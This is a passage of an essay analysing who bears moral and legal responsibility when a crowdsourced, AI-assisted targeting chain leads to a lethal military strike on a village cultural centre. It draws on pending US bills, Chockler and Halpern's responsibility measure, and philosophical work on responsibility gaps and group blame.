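| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Error rates no higher than those of trained people | Introduced in March |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Extra human review of uncertain outputs | Introduced 2 June |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act (Kelly and Cotton) | A study of how AI affects operators' skills and performance | Introduced |
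| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (House) | Human judgment in decisions to use lethal force | Introduced 17 July |

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate had only a committee draft, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The two chambers still had to agree on one text. On 22 October, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress was still urging them to include limits on AI.

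The Senate draft's requirement for records would be the most useful to an investigator, provided that it covers software that recommends targets as well as weapons that choose their own. Congress could also require the military to check targets suggested by AI against a source that does not use AI. However, the cultural centre would have passed that check on the strength of five phone reports, unless the rule also required someone to find out whether the reports were independent and recent. Just Security notes that the Senate bills leave open how much time and information an operator needs, and doubts that people exercise meaningful control if they approve only a system's final output, which is what the approving officer did.

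Published summaries of these bills mention no right to compensation for victims. Congress already requires the Pentagon to maintain a centre that develops training and doctrine for protecting civilians. The administration has tried to close the centre, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* cites a defence official who says Congress must change the law first.

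## Deciding who is to blame morally

Compensation from the State would not settle whether anyone wronged the eleven people who died in the cultural centre. A court would probably convict nobody, but people can deserve blame for acts that break no criminal law. They usually deserve it only if they helped cause the harm, knew or should have known that it might happen, had some control over whether it did, and had a reasonable alternative. Braham and van Hees use a similar list in *Voids or Fragmentation*. In their example of the last condition, a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by seriously risking death is not responsible for it.

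### Where the conditions weaken

Nearly everyone in the chain helped to cause the strike. Braham and van Hees count an act as a cause if some set of actual conditions was enough to produce the result with the act but not without it. The woman's report and any two of the copies were enough to put the cultural centre in the operator's queue, so each neighbour's copy counts as a cause, even though the centre would still have been queued if any one neighbour had not sent theirs. The link is weakest for the labellers, since someone who drew boxes around fifty lorries out of a hundred thousand probably made no difference to the classifier's scores.

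Few people had the knowledge they needed, and the officer who had to approve the attack had hardly any. But ignorance excuses people only if they were not at fault for it, and the operator could easily have opened the reports.

The reporters had no control over what happened after they sent their reports, and the engineers had most of their influence months earlier. That left the operator, the officer and the crew with the most control over the strike.

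People all along the chain had good alternatives, most of which would have taken little effort. The neighbours could have written that they had heard about the soldiers from someone else. The engineers could have added a box for hearsay, the officer could have asked when anyone had last seen a soldier, and the crew could have waited half an hour. The woman could have avoided contributing to the strike only by keeping quiet about enemy soldiers in her village, and nobody could fairly have demanded that of her.

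### How much each person's act mattered

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) proposes a measure of how much one act mattered to a result. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on that act alone. An act that was not a cause has a degree of 0. When a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the election, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. When the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

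The fusion system in the cultural centre case needed three reports. With five reports, two others would have to be removed before a particular neighbour's copy became decisive. If twelve people in another village had independently reported a site, nine others would have to be removed before any one person's report became decisive.

| Person | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
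| First reporter | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the four neighbours | 2 | 1/3 |
| Operator | 0 | 1 |
| Approving officer | 0 | 1 |
| Drone crew | 0 | 1 |
| Each of twelve independent reporters elsewhere | 9 | 1/10 |

The first reporter has a degree of 1 because the neighbours would have had nothing to copy without her. The operator, the officer and the crew each have a degree of 1 because the attack needed the agreement of all three.

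The neighbours' figure depends on ruling out impossible cases, as Chockler and Halpern allow. One such case is that the woman wrote nothing but two neighbours still sent copies of her report. If we counted it, a third neighbour's copy would become decisive after only one change, and that neighbour's degree of responsibility would rise to 1/2.

Timing also affects responsibility. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, so Billy's throw is not a cause, even though his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. The last two neighbours resemble Billy, because the site was already in the queue when they sent their copies. Their degree of responsibility for putting it there is arguably 0. But they raised the count the officer saw from three to five, so they still contributed to the attack if the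 officer would have hesitated at three.

The measure gives the woman's two acts different degrees of responsibility. If she had posted in the village group without writing to the chatbot, the neighbours' four copies would still have been enough for the site to reach the operator, so her report to the army has a degree of only 1/3. If she had written to the chatbot without posting, the army would have had only one report and the site would not have reached the operator, so her post has a degree of 1. That post warned her neighbours to keep away from the building. It would be absurd to blame her for it, so a high degree of responsibility in this sense is not the same as fault.

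These degrees are also not shares of a fixed total, and those for the cultural centre add up to 5⅓. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that the formula ignores how many of the groups that could have produced a result include a given person. It instead uses the Shapley value, which averages the difference each person makes by joining in, over every order in which the people could have joined. For these eight participants, counting the crew as one, the woman, the operator, the officer and the crew would each get about 23 per cent, and each neighbour just under 2 per cent. These shares add up to 100 per cent, but the woman who told the truth gets as much as the officer who approved the attack.

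Chockler writes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) that the 1/(k + 1) measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. If this is also true of strikes, people in the village may hold the woman more responsible than the neighbours who lied about what they saw.

The measure is more useful for checking evidence than for assigning blame. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to find weak points in a system, because nothing else can make up for the failure of a component with a degree of 1. Twelve independent reports with a degree of 1/10 each would still reach the threshold if any nine were false. The cultural centre's five reports, by contrast, all depended on one person. A fusion system that calculated this figure could warn the operator when a target listed with five sources actually depended on a single source with a degree of 1.

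### What each person could expect

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they believe before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The man with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as anyone else to have the bullet, each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

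Suppose that before the woman wrote anything, she should have estimated a one in ten chance that the army would attack because of her, and a one in a hundred chance that civilians would have replaced the soldiers by then. Her degree of blame for the deaths would be at most 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand.

The officer's degree of blame depends on which beliefs we use to calculate it. An officer who took the summary at face value would have put the chance that the barracks was empty at about one in 5,800. If displaced families were sheltering in a quarter of such empty buildings, the degree of blame would be about one in 23,000. But the evidence the army held gave only a 56 per cent chance that soldiers were still there. For an officer who had asked the obvious questions, the degree of blame would be 0.44 × 0.25, or 11 per cent.

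Chockler and Halpern illustrate the same problem with a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero if judged by what he knew, but high if judged by what he should have known, and a lawyer for the patient's family would argue for the higher figure. Their formula does not determine which figure to use. In the officer's case the higher figure is fairer, because asking would have taken a minute.

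Even a high degree of blame in Chockler and Halpern's sense would not prove wrongdoing, because their definition deliberately leaves out a person's intentions and other options. They say President Truman was undoubtedly to blame in this sense for deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that whether he acted wrongly depends partly on what else he could have done. The woman told the truth about soldiers occupying her village, had no reason to expect families in the hall, and had no better way to help, so she deserves no moral blame. Her neighbours deserve a little for claiming to have seen what they had only read.

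### Four kinds of gap

People who say that a strike leaves a responsibility gap may mean different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of gap in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*.

| Gap | What is missing | Is it present in the cultural centre case? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, because everyone has a legitimate excuse | Partly. Several people were careless, but nobody did anything as bad as the result |
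| Moral accountability | People who can explain to others why they acted as they did | Yes. The officer could not explain why the army counted one witness as five |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain and justify the decision to a public body | It depends on whether the State opens its records to an inquiry |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent the harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Yes. The engineers and the operator both thought that checking was the officer's job |

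The gap in active responsibility came first and helped produce the others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide it into two problems. Some people do not realise they have a duty, like the engineers who thought their work ended with the test results. Others know their duty but lack the training to fulfil it or the strength to resist pressure. An example would be an operator who knew the reports ought to be read but whose supervisor complained about delays.

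Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that when a government office automates its decisions, discretion moves from officials who meet the public to programmers whom hardly anyone supervises. This makes public accountability difficult, and it has little to do with machine learning. In the cultural centre case, engineers set the rule that three reports make a target, and so decided how much evidence justifies putting a building at risk of attack. A family that wanted to challenge that decision would not know whom to ask.

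Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn against expecting a technical fix, such as software that explains its outputs. A perfect explanation of the classifier's 0.84 score for one lorry would not have shown the officer that the five sources were the same woman. They also do not think a machine's unpredictability excuses a trained commander who knowingly deploys it. By the same reasoning, the commander who initialled the memo about empty sites deserves more blame than anyone in the original case.

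### When a procedure leaves nobody responsible

Some philosophers and economists study how the rules for making a decision can create a responsibility void, an outcome for which no individual is responsible. Suppose three reviewers on a targeting board vote separately on whether soldiers are in a building, whether it is free of civilians, and whether it is worth attacking. Each reviewer answers no to a different question and yes to the other two, so each opposes the attack. But every question gets two yes votes out of three, so the board approves the attack. Braham and van Hees discuss committees of this kind and report the philosopher Philip Pettit's conclusion that none of the members can be held responsible for a result they all opposed.

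Braham and van Hees (2009) called such conclusions too quick in an earlier draft of *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. The three reviewers on the targeting board could have refused to use a voting rule that hides their overall view, or said before the attack that they all opposed it. In practice, anyone who foresaw the result and kept quiet would deserve blame.

Responsibility works differently when people decide one after another. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) analyses the launch of American Minuteman missiles. The president must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. All three are responsible for a launch, because each could have prevented it. But if the missiles stay in their silos during an enemy attack, none of them is responsible, because no one could have guaranteed a launch alone.

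The cultural centre chain has the same structure, since the operator, the officer and the crew each had a veto. On this account, the strike left no responsibility void, but a failure to strike could. If the chain had missed a real barracks and soldiers from it had later killed villagers, nobody in the chain could have ensured an attack alone. Adding vetoes therefore makes it easier to assign responsibility for a wrongful strike but harder to assign it for a missed one.

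Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone can see what the others have done, a procedure has no gaps only if every possible course of events reaches a point where one person can force either result. They call this an "elected dictatorship". An army could come close by giving one officer the power to order or forbid each attack, but that would remove the independent checks that might catch the officer's mistakes.

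None of the twelve independent reporters in the earlier comparison could have kept their site out of the queue by staying silent. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) gives a similar example, in which three factories choose simultaneously where to dump a pollutant. No factory can save the fish by its own choice alone, so none is responsible for their death. The paper concludes that simultaneous decisions are probably the worst arrangement for holding individuals responsible for the result.

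Having a veto is too weak a test of blame, however. An officer who refused every attack would never kill a civilian, so under this test every officer who approves an attack is responsible for whatever goes wrong. Naumov and Tao add that people must also know how to avoid the result, which excuses someone who picks the short straw without being able to tell the straws apart. But it doesn't excuse the officer, who knew that refusing would protect everyone in the hall from this attack. The test also needs the condition from the bank teller example, that the person had a reasonable alternative. The officer could not reasonably have refused all attacks during an invasion, but could reasonably have asked how old the reports were.

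Braham and van Hees also prove that if no single person can dictate the outcome, a procedure can prevent voids only by allowing fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. This is a fair description of the cultural centre case. The neighbours are responsible for the false count of eyewitnesses, the engineers for presenting that count as evidence, and the operator for forwarding it unread. The officer is responsible for approving an attack without knowing how old the evidence was, and the crew for firing without seeing a soldier. Relatives may find this unsatisfying because they want someone to answer for the deaths rather than for a count or a summary.

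### Whether a group can be to blame

If individual faults add up to less than the harm, a group may be responsible for the rest. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) uses Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company was extremely sloppy about safety, but nobody was found legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List, who developed his theory of group agents with Pettit, thinks that a company like this can itself be responsible, even when no member is.

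He admits that a gap alone does not prove this. If pedestrians happen to converge unforeseeably on a town centre and a stampede injures some of them, perhaps nobody is responsible, as with an earthquake. A group can be responsible only if it can make moral judgments about its choices and act on them, has or can reasonably get the information it needs, and controls what it does. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, similarly requires that the members work together toward shared goals across varied situations.

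The targeting chain as a whole fails this test. The woman and her neighbours had not joined any organisation, had no part in the army's decisions and could not have discussed whether to attack. The engineers worked for a supplier with its own goals. All these people had no shared procedure for forming a common view, noticing a mistake and changing course. They were more organised than the pedestrians because software connected them, but passing messages through software does not make the senders a group that can deliberate.

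The army meets the conditions for moral blame. It has goals, keeps records of what it takes to be true, and acts on both. It has lawyers and rules for judging its own conduct, and it can change those rules. Its database contained the time of every report, so it had reasonable access to the information even though no single member had put it all together. It was also free to delay the strike. The supplier may meet the conditions too, since a company can decide how its product counts sources and what to tell its customers.

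One objection is that a group's beliefs and intentions are only shorthand for those of its members, a view held by the philosopher Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes. But the targeting board's approval cannot be shorthand for what its members thought, because all three opposed the attack. A better objection is that an army cannot feel guilt, so it is unclear what blaming it achieves. It can still admit what it did, apologise and change its procedures, all things people usually want from someone they blame.

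### Carelessness as disregard

Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, would not blame the institution alone. They argue that people deserve blame when their conduct expresses a lack of proper regard for others, which it can do even when nobody intended or foresaw the harm. A person who cared enough about the people in a building would have tried harder to find out who they were. Someone who says "I didn't know" may therefore still be to blame, depending on how hard they tried to find out.

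They draw on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who separates genuine accidents, which nobody could reasonably have foreseen, from "systemic collateral damage", where an organisation's rules and habits make the same kind of mistake likely to recur. If soldiers had left a hall through a cellar nobody knew about, a strike on the hall would be a genuine accident. The strike on the cultural centre was systemic, because a system that counts copies of a report as separate witnesses and hides how old the reports are will eventually send a missile to the wrong place.

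Talbert and Wolfendale propose judging how much care is enough by the principle that non-combatants everywhere have an equal claim not to be harmed. So American planners should show at least as much care for foreign civilians as they would expect an enemy to show for Americans. The comparison still works in the cultural centre case, even though the dead were the army's fellow citizens. If the government would not accept a twelve-second check before a strike on a hall in its own capital, it should not have accepted one before a strike in an occupied village.

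Talbert and Wolfendale conclude that few if any civilian deaths from American drone strikes are honest mistakes that excuse those involved. They point out that the US military often investigated such deaths badly and covered some of them up, so its own staff could not learn how often strikes went wrong. This is a strong case against the institution but a weaker one against individuals, because the same secrecy makes it harder for a drone pilot to know that anything is wrong. Talbert and Wolfendale accept that a commander's honest and reasonable belief can still lead to an unjustified death.

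On their account, the officer deserves blame for approving the destruction of a village hall on the strength of one undated line. The operator's twelve seconds are harder to judge, because they may show either indifference or the effect of a lack of feedback on a conscientious person. An investigator could look in the logs for evidence of which it was. An operator who opened the reports for schools and hospitals but not for barracks was at least trying to be careful where it seemed to matter.

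### Whether the gap is real, and whether it matters

Several philosophers think that writers such as Matthias and Sparrow have exaggerated the problem. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that the case for a gap wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. His argument is even stronger for the cultural centre, where people approved the target and fired. It supports blaming senior officers who chose to use the chain, if they could have found out how it worked.

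Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He points out that responsibility takes several forms and that people can adapt how they hold one another to account. If nobody deserves punishment, we can still demand an explanation, an apology or repair. This is good advice, but it may only describe the problem in different terms. A mother whose child died in such a strike can get a full explanation and still reasonably feel that nobody has answered for the death.

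Peter Königs asked in 2022 when responsibility gaps arise and why anyone should worry about them. He is not convinced that they would have bad consequences or make a war unjust. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give three reasons for concern about gaps in culpability: people with a ready excuse have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to get compensation, and the public may lose faith that wrongs can be understood and put right. No-fault compensation could address the second concern and part of the first. Public trust is harder to measure, but secrecy after a strike probably damages it more than the absence of a culprit does.

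Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that responsibility gaps exist and compare them to the collapse of a bridge that everyone had built with proper care. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise their view, society can tolerate such failures if the technology reduces the overall risk, protects each person as well as possible, and fails as rarely as engineers can manage. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that there is no agreement yet on what proper care means for AI, and that engineers should not decide it alone. The comparison also fits the cultural centre case poorly, because counting one report five times would not usually be considered proper care.

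John Danaher goes further, arguing in a 2022 article that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices in which every option wrongs someone, and letting a machine decide may spare them some of the guilt, which can be heavy. For example, an officer with one air defence battery and two towns under attack can protect only one, and people in the other may die. It might be kinder to let software choose by a rule that everyone has accepted in advance. But the attack on the cultural centre was not a tragic choice, because the officer could have checked without sacrificing anyone. A gap is not worth having if it spares people the discomfort of having been careless.

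### Deciding in advance who will answer

Another response is to assign responsibility before a disaster rather than search for it afterwards. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), an article from the US Naval Academy's ethics centre, compares this to how institutions distribute income. No individual can work out a fair share of everything alone, so a society sets rules. Similarly, it is unfair to expect a commander to predict everything a fast and complicated weapon will do, so institutions should decide who answers for what.

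The article distinguishes between ways of holding people to account, such as criminal punishment, compensation, damage to a career and public disapproval. A company might pay the victims while a commander loses a promotion. To distribute responsibility fairly, rule-makers should imagine not knowing which position they will occupy. A general who might end up as a young lieutenant would not let lieutenants take all the blame. For a crowdsourced chain, rule-makers should also imagine being the woman with the phone or a child asleep in the hall.

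People choosing rules without knowing what their own position would be would probably make the supplier pay if it concealed error rates, and remove the commander if known faults went unrepaired. They would hold the operator responsible only for skipping a check that the army had clearly assigned and allowed time for.

The weakness of this approach is that assigning a penalty does not make anyone guilty. If the officer on duty always loses a promotion after a bad strike, an officer who did everything right will sometimes be punished. Sparrow's objection to holding officers responsible for what they cannot control still applies. The rules work better before a strike than after one, because they give people duties to fulfil or neglect. If the army had told the operator to confirm the age of every sighting and given them time to do it, a twelve-second glance would have been a clear failure. Clear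 duties therefore close part of the culpability gap by removing excuses.

Someone also has to include civilians in the system's aims. The article describes computer simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics, and which influence what equipment officers later receive. The simulations contain no civilians, so their results cannot include civilian casualties.

### Blaming the nearest person

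When no one has assigned responsibility in advance, everyone can pass it on. According to Longo, designers usually say that they built only an early framework, testers that the system met its requirements, managers that they relied on experts, and operators that the system acted by itself. Each reply may be true, and the blame then tends to fall on whoever is least able to pass it on.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Longo cites a 2022 article in which Ben Green warns that rules requiring a human in the loop can make things worse by encouraging rubber-stamping and shifting responsibility from institutions to frontline staff.

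The operator at the cultural centre deserves some blame, because opening the reports was easy and lives depended on it. But an army can test whether it is making the operator a scapegoat by showing the same screen, at the same pace, to a hundred other trained operators. If ten of them forward the site without opening the reports, the operator was unusually careless, but if ninety do, most of the blame belongs to the people who designed the screen, set the pace and never told operators how their earlier decisions had turned out.

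The woman could become a scapegoat too. Relatives of the dead will probably never learn the officer's name, but everyone in the village group read her post. They may conclude that she caused the strike on the hall, and a formula that gives her a degree of responsibility of 1 would seem to confirm it. The army could relieve her of that blame by publicly admitting that it attacked on old evidence it had failed to check. It should not mention phone reports, because the soldiers who occupy her village will also read the statement.
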